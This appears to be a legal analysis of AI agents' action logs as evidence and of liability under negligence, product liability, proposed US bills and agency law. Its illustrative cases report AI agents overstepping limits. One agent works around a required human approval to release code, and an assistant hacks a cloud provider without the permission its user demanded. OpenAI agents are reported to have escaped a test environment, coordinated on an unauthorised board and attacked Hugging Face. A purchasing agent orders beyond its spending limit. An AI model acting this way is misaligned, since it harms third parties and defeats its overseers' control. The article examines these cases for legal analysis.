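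An AI agent's explanation of why it chose a file is not hearsay under the current definition, because the agent is not a person. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably unsuitable for such statements, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disagrees. He would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit, according to the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts that did this would also have to decide whether an AI agent's remarks count as its deployer's own, as an employee's remarks on the job do. The answer could determine whether the victim can use the agent's explanation against the bureau.

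### Reliability and proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 sets a stricter standard for expert evidence. The party offering the testimony must show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably. The standard also covers any AI tool the expert relied on. State courts apply similar tests. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember what prompt he had entered. The court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt, and found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

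Nothing clearly requires the same showing when a party offers AI output without an expert. Bellin's example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to the output itself.

The version the committee published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", except the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commentators thought the phrase was too broad. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 applies to evidence that is a product of artificial intelligence, that a party offers without an expert witness, and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The party offering such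 evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

A bare action record probably fails the third condition. Ordinary software records that an email went out at 14:07:20, and someone who had watched the screen could testify to the same thing without expertise. A lawyer could argue that every tool call is a product of AI, because the draft's definition of AI includes a system that makes decisions influencing "real or virtual environments". But the employee would be offering the record of the tool call to prove what the AI agent did, not that its judgement was sound. According to the draft note from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the rule is meant to stop parties from evading Rule 702 by offering AI output in place of an expert's opinion, and a record that an email went out doesn't replace anyone's opinion.

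An AI agent's explanations and inferences are harder to classify. Suppose the log contains a message from the AI agent saying that it opened the file and found only Harlow Dental's payslips. An AI agent could get this wrong, but the message might still fall outside Rule 707 because reading names on payslips takes no expertise. If the AI agent had instead concluded from network traffic that an intruder swapped the files, the rule would apply, because a human witness would need expertise to say the same.

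Action logs could also help a party satisfy Rule 707. Under the draft note, judges would consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A saved prompt might have helped the expert in *Weber*.

At the end of 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft, and it may never become law. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May not to publish the revised text for further comment until experts had examined it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes an October symposium on whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the draft, it could take effect no earlier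 than December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

### Weight

Even if the judge admits the log, the jury can disbelieve it. Suppose the bureau's log lists payslips_october_harlow.pdf as the attachment, but the email on Harlow Dental's server has the file for all clients attached. Both records may well be admissible, so the jury would have to decide which is right. It would probably prefer Harlow Dental's, because that firm had no reason to change its record.

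If the log has no entry for a second email that afternoon, the bureau will want the jury to infer that the AI agent didn't send one. In the US, Rule 803(7), the counterpart of the business records exception, lets a party use a missing entry in a regularly kept record to prove that something did not happen, unless the other side shows a lack of trustworthiness. The inference is reasonable for a system that records every email by default. It is weaker if the agent's logging software is known to drop entries, but to argue this, the employee needs to find out about the gaps before the trial.

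### The English presumption that computers work

An English court hearing the employee's claim would admit the log more readily. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 removed the bar on hearsay in civil cases, and section 9 admits a business's records without further proof if one of its officers signs a certificate. Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules also treats the employee as accepting that a document the bureau discloses is authentic, unless the employee serves notice requiring the bureau to prove it.

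The more controversial rule is the common law presumption that the computer was working, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarised this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it is not. If someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must then prove that it worked.

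Criminal courts used to start from the opposite position. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of its contents unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, called the section "somewhat onerous" when the Law Commission, the official law reform body, consulted on it. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, which took effect in 2000. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that repeal brought back the older common law presumption, so defendants again had to show that the computer was at fault.

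### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette.

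Fujitsu recorded Horizon's faults in its Known Error Log, but subpostmasters on trial did not get to see it. The log became important when about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

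Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, tried to challenge the computer evidence at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers hired an expert and repeatedly asked for more data from Fujitsu. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that was causing discrepancies in dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

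Horizon even had a form of tamper-evidence. Fujitsu sealed its audit data with checksums, which work like hashes, and its witnesses told courts that staff recalculated them whenever they retrieved the data. A matching checksum indicated that nobody had altered the data in the archive. It could not show that a bug had produced a false figure or an engineer had inserted a transaction before the data was sealed, because the system sealed those entries along with the rest.

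For an AI agent, the equivalent of the Known Error Log would be the system provider's bug reports, and the equivalent of Fujitsu's remote access would be whatever administrators can do to the harness. The employee in the payroll case would need records of both, but action logs normally include neither.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. SystemTek's *Computer evidence in UK courts to be interrogated* (2025) reports the government's position that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption would not stop parties from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, since the Post Office could have given a misleading assurance under section 69 too. But section 69 at least required the prosecution to produce some evidence that the computer worked, whereas under the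 presumption a defendant had to find a fault in a system that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could inspect.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice collected evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in March 2026, in which Lord Beamish supported an amendment on computer evidence and complained that the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. A minister, Lord Stockwood, was more encouraging, saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The Starmer government, which started the review, left office in 2026.

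It is also unclear whether the reform would cover action logs. The ministry proposed to include evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or automated reports based on entries in handheld devices. It proposed to exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails, photographs and the contents of a mobile phone. An action log has features of both, since it captures an email but also contains a record that the software generated of who approved the email and what happened next. The review concerns only criminal proceedings, so it would not directly help an employee who sues the bureau for negligence.

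### Laws that give cryptographic records a special status

Some legislatures and courts have adopted presumptions specifically for cryptographic records. The European Union did so in its eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services, which it amended in 2024 to add electronic ledgers. Vermont's statute on blockchain records is section 1913 of title 12 of its code. China's Supreme People's Court included blockchain evidence in its Online Litigation Rules, which took effect in August 2021.

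| Rule | Which records qualify | What the court presumes or may find |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 41(2) | Data with a qualified electronic timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data attached to them is intact |
| EU, Article 45k(2) | Records in a qualified electronic ledger | The records are in a unique and accurate chronological order and are intact |
| Vermont, § 1913(b)(3) | Facts or records verified through a valid application of blockchain technology | The record is authentic, was added at the stated time, and was added by the person the blockchain identifies |
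| China, Article 16 | Data stored with blockchain technology that passes a technical check | Nobody has tampered with the data since it went onto the blockchain |

Other evidence can rebut all of these presumptions. The bureau's own hash chain would not qualify for the EU ledger rule, because Article 45l requires one or more qualified trust service providers (officially supervised companies) to create and manage the ledger. It probably wouldn't count as a blockchain in Vermont either, since the statute defines one as a decentralised ledger or database. The bureau's easiest option would be to buy a qualified timestamp for each checkpoint. An EU court would then presume that the hash existed at the stated time and has not changed, and the bureau's expert could show that the log produces the same hash. Under Articles 41(1) and 45k(1), a court can't reject an ordinary timestamp or ledger solely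 because it is electronic or not qualified, but the bureau would have to prove its accuracy without a presumption.

Vermont also makes admission easier. If a qualified person states under oath when the record entered and left the blockchain, and that keeping it there was regular practice, the record is self-authenticating and counts as a business record, unless there are signs that it is untrustworthy. But the statute expressly excludes any presumption about the "truthfulness, accuracy, validity, or legal status" of the contents. The employee need only produce evidence against the presumed facts, not prove that the underlying record is wrong.

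The Chinese rules deal most directly with errors that occur before a record reaches the blockchain. Suppose the bureau changes the attachment's name at 14:12 and puts the log on a blockchain at 14:15. The technical check would succeed, and under Article 16 the court could find that nobody had altered the log after 14:15. If the employee gives reasons to think the log was already false by then, Article 18 requires the court to examine the point. The court can ask the bureau to prove or explain where the data came from, how its software generated it and how the bureau stored it. If the bureau has no reasonable explanation and no other evidence supports the log, the court will not accept it as authentic.

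## Which logged facts matter in negligence and product liability?

A judge who accepts the payroll log as accurate still has to decide what its entries mean in law. The employee's lawyers have to show which facts support which parts of a claim. A fact that strengthens the case against one firm often helps another firm's defence. For example, if the system provider's software warned the bureau against giving the AI agent access to every client's files, and the log shows that the bureau dismissed the warning, the employee has a stronger claim against the bureau and a weaker one against the provider.

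The table covers six kinds of fact that might appear in an action log or in the records that firms keep alongside it.

| Logged fact | Where it matters | Towards whom it moves blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Causation, design defect | The developer, if that version had a known fault; the deployer, if it kept using a version that the developer had replaced for safety reasons |
| System prompt (the AI agent's standing instructions) | Breach, causation, later modification | The firm that wrote the faulty instruction or left out a necessary one |
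| Tool permissions | Breach, causation | The deployer that granted them; the system provider, if its product offered no way to narrow them |
| A warning that someone ignored | Breach, failure to warn | The person or firm that received the warning |
| User override, such as switching off an approval step | Causation, the user's own fault | The user; the system provider as well, if the design encouraged overrides |
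| Earlier similar incidents | Breach, foreseeability, failure to warn | Anyone who knew, or should have known, about them |

### Duty of care

Logs help least in establishing a duty of care. Whether the developer owes one to someone who works for a client of a business that uses its model depends on their relationship and on policy, regardless of what the agent did. Members of IMDA's group suggested two arguments for a wider duty. The first is that firms intend their AI agents for use at scale, and people already expect firms to fix security flaws after release. The second is that firms that control where and how an agent runs should arguably have its potential victims in mind. A log could support the second argument by showing which firm set the agent's permissions, but a court would still have to decide how far such a duty extends.

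Another obstacle is that the employee lost money to a fraudster but suffered no injury or property damage. Courts in England and most US states restrict negligence claims for such purely financial loss. The bureau might still owe a duty because it had taken on the job of handling the employee's pay data. The developer had not taken on that job, so this basis for a duty would not apply to it, whatever the log recorded.

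### Breach

IMDA's group decided what care was reasonable by first looking at what each party controlled. A developer could train its model to follow instructions, build in limits against illegal or harmful acts, and tell other firms about remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. A system provider could test the finished AI agent for unsafe actions and give users a workable way to supervise it. A tooling provider whose tool did exactly what the model requested bears less responsibility, unless it could easily have blocked the action, for instance because it involved a known harmful website.

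The log can show which of these precautions were in place. The employee's best evidence against the bureau is probably the permission setting, which let the AI agent open every client's files for a job that needed only Harlow Dental's. If the bureau's system prompt told the AI agent to check each attachment for other clients' data, the bureau looks more careful and the model's failure to follow instructions looks more important. If the system provider had written a default instruction to send the most complete file available, the employee would have a reason to sue the provider.

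A detailed log can support both sides of a dispute. IMDA's paper describes an AI agent that fixed a bug in a company's software but needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his approval. A log of this episode would help the company show that it had an approval rule, but it would also show that the agent could get around the rule. The company's opponents would then ask why nobody had enforced the rule in software.

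A log also cannot determine the standard of care. In IMDA's test case, a user called Alice tells her assistant to ask before taking any sensitive or high-impact action, and repeats this with every new task. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". The log would contain her prompts, but whether she should also have watched the assistant at midnight depends on how much supervision it is reasonable to expect from ordinary people. Members worried that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden, especially as AI agents take on more tasks.

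The victim's own records can matter too. The group assumed that the cloud provider hacked by Alice's assistant had industry-standard security. If the provider's logs showed that it had ignored a security alert the week before the hack, a court might reduce the provider's damages for contributory negligence, which is a claimant's failure to take reasonable care of their own interests.

### Causation

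Causation usually depends on what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, and a log records only what did happen. Sometimes the answer is obvious anyway. An AI agent that could open only Harlow Dental's folder could not have attached a file stored elsewhere, so the employee can show that the broad permissions made the leak possible.

Other precautions only reduce the chance of an error. Suppose the employee argues that the bureau should have told the AI agent to check attachments for other clients' data. If the log contains the model version, the system prompt, the original instruction and the files available, an expert can rebuild the task and run it many times with and without the extra instruction. If the agent attaches the wrong file in 40 of 1,000 runs without it and in 10 of 1,000 runs with it, the instruction would have prevented 30 of every 40 errors, so the probability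 that its absence caused this leak is 75%.

In general, if the error rate is *p*₁ without the precaution and *p*₀ with it, the probability of causation is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁. If the instruction had cut the errors only from 40 to 30, that probability would be 25%. The employee would then lose on causation under the usual "more likely than not" standard, however careless the omission was.

The calculation assumes that the instruction prevents errors without causing new ones, and that the test matches the conditions on 3 November. Judges may also hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone. Nobody can run the test if the log omits the model version or the developer has withdrawn that version.

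Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the same uncertainty arises in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Courts have found ways to handle those cases, and he would extend similar solutions to AI. Some US states, for instance, compensate patients in proportion to the chance of recovery they lost because of a doctor's mistake. Under that approach, the employee in the second version of the test would receive a quarter of the loss instead of nothing.

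Reasoning traces offer more direct evidence of cause, if a court can trust them. In IMDA's test case, the trace shows that the assistant recognised the hack as a high-impact action that needed Alice's permission, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class she wanted might soon fill up. This suggests that a more careful prompt would have made no difference, which makes Alice less to blame. The group was unsure whether a court should accept the trace as an accurate account of the decision.

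Action logs are less useful for tracing an error back to the model's training. As members of the group pointed out, there is no agreed number of examples that makes a model "properly trained". The developer also holds most of the relevant evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) likewise argues that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes liability hard to establish. It draws on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software to propose that developers document their safety work.

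### Foreseeability

Foreseeability helps decide whether a duty of care exists and which losses the claimant can recover. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is a leading case on the difference between the type of harm and how it happens. A boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

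Some members of IMDA's group applied the same reasoning to AI agents. They argued that an agent's strange behaviour often affects only how the harm happens, so existing law can still assign liability for a familiar type of loss. This argument works well for the payroll leak, because fraud is an obvious danger when bank details reach the wrong people.

It works less well for Alice's assistant. Hacking a cloud provider was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from booking a class, and the strangers whose leaked data led to identity theft had little connection to that task. Members also expected that, as AI agents become more general and autonomous, they may cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen. The victim might then bear the loss unless lawmakers decide otherwise.

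Other members replied that unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Everyone involved knows that AI agents behave in unexpected ways, so those who choose to give one a web browser or more autonomy might be taken to accept the risk. But the group acknowledged that this argument doesn't identify any particular type of harm. If it were enough to foresee that something unexpected might happen, the foreseeability test would exclude almost nothing, and negligence would come much closer to strict liability.

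Earlier incidents support a narrower and stronger argument. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the evaluator METR, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that more than 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

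*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an argument by Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, that only the first company whose AI agents carried out a hack could say it didn't know they might. Kajunju was discussing knowledge under US hacking law, but the argument is stronger in negligence, where it is enough that a company should have known.

The most damaging entry for the payroll bureau might be one from September showing that the AI agent picked another client's file and someone caught the mistake. The bureau could then hardly call the November leak unforeseeable. The entry's date matters as much as its content, because a report written after the leak does not show what the bureau knew beforehand. An outside checkpoint from September would stop the bureau from quietly removing the entry, or a supplier from quietly adding a warning it never gave.

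### Design defects

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the defendant's conduct. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, adapts the usual tests to AI systems. Under its design test, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant would not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

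One wrong attachment is weak evidence of a defective design. Records from many customers would show how often the error occurs and whether another design avoids it, but the system provider has those records and the employee doesn't. The bureau's log helps by identifying the model version. This matters because suppliers can change an AI product many times after its first release, and the bill's test applies to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it.

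The bill would also let a court infer a defect without identifying it if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. Anat Lior's example of the autonomous vehicle that runs a red light relies on a similar inference.

This makes a fairly basic log more useful. The employee could use it to show that the instruction named the right client and that the email tool worked correctly, without finding out what went wrong inside the model. The bureau's supplier would reply that people also attach the wrong file, and that an ordinary mistake doesn't prove a defect. Lior's reasoning is more convincing for an act that a properly working system would almost never perform.

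Herbosch instead proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Traditionally, this is a fault that makes a product depart from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a sound batch. A claimant who proves such a defect generally does not have to show carelessness or a better design. But the bureau's action log would not show what the training data contained. At most, the employee could use the model version to identify which of the developer's training records to request.

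### Warnings and later changes

A failure-to-warn claim depends heavily on dates. Under the AI LEAD Act, the claimant would have to show that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. The developer would not have to warn about risks obvious to an ordinary user. Useful records would therefore include incident reports from before the release, the version of the manual the bureau received, and any warning shown on screen.

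If the bureau dismissed a specific warning about shared folders, much of the blame moves from the system provider to the bureau. A record that someone accepted the terms of use proves far less. Members of IMDA's group worried that firms could tell customers that AI agents "may act unexpectedly" and then leave them with all the risk. They also recognised that it's hard to list specific dangers for a product that people can use for almost anything. The log needs to include the text of the warning, because a click alone doesn't show what the user learned.

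Changes after the sale can also shift liability from the developer to the deployer. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which is a deliberate change by the deployer that alters the product's purpose, function or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A deployer that made such a change would be liable as a developer.

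The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, has a narrower exception. Prompt engineering and routine fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would not count as substantial alterations. The developer would also have to prove that an alteration occurred and that it caused the harm. A dated history of the bureau's system prompt might therefore help the developer under the Senate bill but have little effect under the model bill.

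The two bills might also treat the employee's loss differently. The AI LEAD Act expressly includes financial injury. The Future of Life Institute's bill relies on each state's product liability law, which ordinarily covers injuries and damaged property but often excludes purely financial loss. In a state that excludes it, the employee's claim would fail even with a perfect record of the defect.

### When the facts are clear and nobody is liable

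IMDA's group accepted that the hack in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, however complete the log. Stanciuc reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that current law might hold nobody responsible if an AI agent did something criminal by human standards.

The Hugging Face attack shows how this can happen in criminal law. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment, complete with a confession, if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, must prove that the defendant knowingly accessed a computer without permission. Johnson reports that nobody at OpenAI had directed the AI agents to hack. Leonard Bailey, a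 former head of a Department of Justice cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current statute. Recording more of the AI agents' actions would not establish human intent.

Weil favours strict liability for advanced AI, arguing that developing it is abnormally dangerous. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI gives the economic argument that companies will create too many risks if they don't pay for them. Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability by themselves, which suggests that negligence will remain the main rule for AI makers unless new legislation changes that. If he is right, evidence of who took care will stay central to these cases.

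Herbosch is more optimistic about existing law, arguing that AI largely resembles traditional products and needs only targeted changes to tort law. He thinks distinct problems arise mainly when systems are highly complex or opaque, and when much of the benefit goes to people who neither develop nor use the AI. He also distinguishes victims by how much control they had over the risk. A driver who chooses an autonomous car has some control, while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved.

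Herbosch's view and Weil's conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different cases. Leaving every client's files open is an ordinary kind of carelessness, so the payroll leak fits Herbosch's account. Alice's case fits Weil's better, because the hardest problem there is deciding who should pay when nobody was careless.

Members of IMDA's group feared that open-ended strict liability would deter useful products and treat careful firms the same as careless ones. Others replied that firms that release unpredictable AI agents should not escape responsibility just because they were careful. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, objects to relying on liability alone, without rules that apply before harm occurs, and wants government or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

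### California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, the bureau could not escape liability by arguing that the AI agent chose the file by itself.

A defendant keeps most other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or presenting evidence that someone else was at fault. The law also doesn't make liability strict, so the employee would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Weil's gap therefore remains, because a negligence claim fails if every firm took reasonable care, even if no one blames the AI agent.

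The banned argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot use "the AI agent did it, not us" as a defence, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen that an AI agent would act as it did. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would also bar the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

AB 316 probably makes logs more valuable to defendants, because a bureau that can't blame the AI agent has a stronger reason to blame another firm and needs evidence to do so. A record showing that the system provider's last update had reopened folders the bureau had closed would help it do that. Blaming Ortiz would help much less, since employers are usually liable for their staff's mistakes at work.

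### Proposed US liability laws

Several proposals would change who is liable, and therefore what parties would need to prove with logs. The AI LEAD Act gained two more cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's latest recorded action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and let federal and state prosecutors pursue both operators and developers, according to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators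 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act the same month. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Congress has passed none of these three proposals, and any bill still pending when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the product liability bill and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, as models for state legislatures to adopt. The ARCH Act covers disasters that cause harm such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption to critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage.

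| Proposal | Who would be liable | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Duty to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers; deployers in some cases | Careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a dangerous defect, plus causation | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents that hack | For operators, knowledge that the AI agent would recklessly cause damage; for developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that it could hack | None in 葉's account |
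| Draft CLAIM Act | Developers | That the developer was responsible for the harm, even if it took reasonable care | None in Stanciuc's account |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect, plus causation | Developers keep logs and test results for at least six years |
| ARCH Act | Developers only | That the model caused catastrophic harm | None |

Logs would have the most varied uses under the AI LEAD Act. The Act defines "developer" broadly enough to include the payroll bureau's system provider, so the employee could use the log against either the provider or the firm that trained the model. The bureau could ask the court to dismiss it from a claim under the Act if a solvent developer was already a defendant and the bureau had not substantially modified or intentionally misused the AI agent. The court's decision could depend on a record of the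 bureau's settings and instructions. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary stresses that the bill prescribes no particular steps for developing AI. This helps explain why the bill relies on whatever records firms choose to keep.

The Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't cover the payroll leak, because nobody hacked anything. In a case like Alice's, the most useful evidence would show what the developer knew: test results showing that the AI agent could break into other systems, earlier attempts to do so, and the safeguards in force at the time. Much of this would come from the developer's records rather than the log of the hack.

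The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is the only one of the five with a clear record-keeping duty. If a developer fails to produce the required records, the court may draw an inference against it on the points the records would have covered. But the duty falls on developers alone, so the bill wouldn't require the bureau to keep records of its permissions or Chen's approval. Those facts could still matter under the bill, because a court would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped the AI agent's actions. Having an approval button would not rule out a defect if nobody had time to use it properly.

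The draft CLAIM Act would make records of the developer's precautions much less important, and under the ARCH Act the claimant would not have to prove a defect either. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this by arguing that victims can't prove negligence or defects when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs. On this view, changing the liability rule is an alternative to improving the evidence. But the victims of a catastrophe would still have to show which model caused it. If an attack involved AI agents built on several companies' models, which developers had to pay could depend on a log of the model versions.

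## When is an AI agent's act legally someone else's act?

If the payroll bureau took reasonable care, the employee's negligence claim against it fails. The bureau might still have to pay under agency law, which can hold a person responsible for someone else's act even if that person did nothing wrong. Agency law also determines when a firm is bound by a contract it left someone else to make.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Both agree that one, the legal agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent can't enter such a relationship because, according to a comment on section 1.04, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. Kleinberger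 (2011) says the same in a textbook, even about programs that serve as intermediaries.

According to the same comment, if a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as for any other faulty instrument. On this view, the payroll email is the bureau's email. But most instruments don't pick a supplier or agree a price, so lawyers also apply the agency rules to AI agents by analogy.

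Suppose the bureau has a second AI agent that buys office equipment. These log entries are also invented.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 November, 09:00 | R. Patel, the office manager, writes a limit of $2,000 per order into the AI agent's instructions |
| 2 November, 09:04 | Patel tells it to order laptops for the four new starters |
| 2 November, 09:11 | AI agent orders 14 laptops at $500 each from Dunmore Computers, stating that it is authorised to buy for the bureau |
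| 2 November, 09:12 | Dunmore accepts the order, for $7,000 |
| 5 November, 10:30 | Patel opens the delivery note, which lists 14 laptops |
| 6 November, 15:00 | Patel hands out all 14 to staff |

### Actual authority

A legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. People disagree about whether software can believe anything, but a court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood from Patel's instruction and limit.

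Authority extends to steps that the instruction implies. In an example from Open Casebook, someone asked to repair your brakes doesn't need separate permission to turn a socket wrench, but may not open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Patel's instruction implies permission to choose a model and arrange delivery. It doesn't cover ten extra laptops, and the order was $5,000 over the limit.

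A log is most useful here because it shows the instruction, the limit and which came first. It can also work against the bureau. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent perform a type of task without intervening may have implicitly authorised it. If the log showed six earlier orders above $2,000, all of which Patel paid without complaint, the written limit would count for much less.

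No instruction covers everything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. Under the Restatement, a human agent in this position should infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes ask. An AI agent unsure how many laptops to buy would be sensible to do the same, and a record of its question and Patel's answer would settle most arguments about authority.

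Delegation makes the record harder to follow. Under the Restatement, a legal agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. An AI agent might create other agents to handle parts of a task. If one of those agents placed the Dunmore order, the bureau would need a log of each hand-off to trace the order back to Patel.

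### Apparent authority

Dunmore can rely on apparent authority instead of proving actual authority. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone is acting with the principal's authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

The AI agent's own statement that it was authorised is therefore not enough. Dunmore would need to point to the bureau's conduct, such as opening a trade account for the AI agent or paying for its earlier orders. If Dunmore can do that, the $2,000 limit in the bureau's log is no defence, because Dunmore never saw it.

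The bureau would do better to send the limit with the order. A grant from an authorization server could include the maximum price in a form that Dunmore's software can check. Dunmore could then hardly claim it reasonably believed the AI agent was free to spend $7,000. The most valuable log entry for this purpose is the record of exactly what the bureau sent to Dunmore.

### Ratification

Even if there was no authority of either kind, the bureau may adopt the order afterwards. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as if the legal agent had been authorised from the start. DeMott was the Reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement.

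A principal can ratify an act by conduct, such as keeping the benefit of a deal, but ordinarily must know the material facts. Patel opened a delivery note listing 14 laptops and then handed them all out, so the log is strong evidence of ratification. An automatic notice that nobody opened would be much weaker evidence.

The doctrine of ratification is hard to apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about unlawful text messages in which five defendants had allegedly ratified a marketing firm's conduct. The federal appeals court refused to find ratification because the firm was not the defendants' agent and did not claim to be. The bureau might argue that a program can't be an agent either. That argument would probably not help it much, since a buyer who knowingly keeps and uses goods has usually accepted them under ordinary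 sales law.

### Scope of employment

The payroll leak involves no contract with the employee, so authority to make contracts is irrelevant. The closest rule is *respondeat superior*, which makes an employer liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee acts within that scope when performing assigned work or doing something subject to the employer's control, but not when pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

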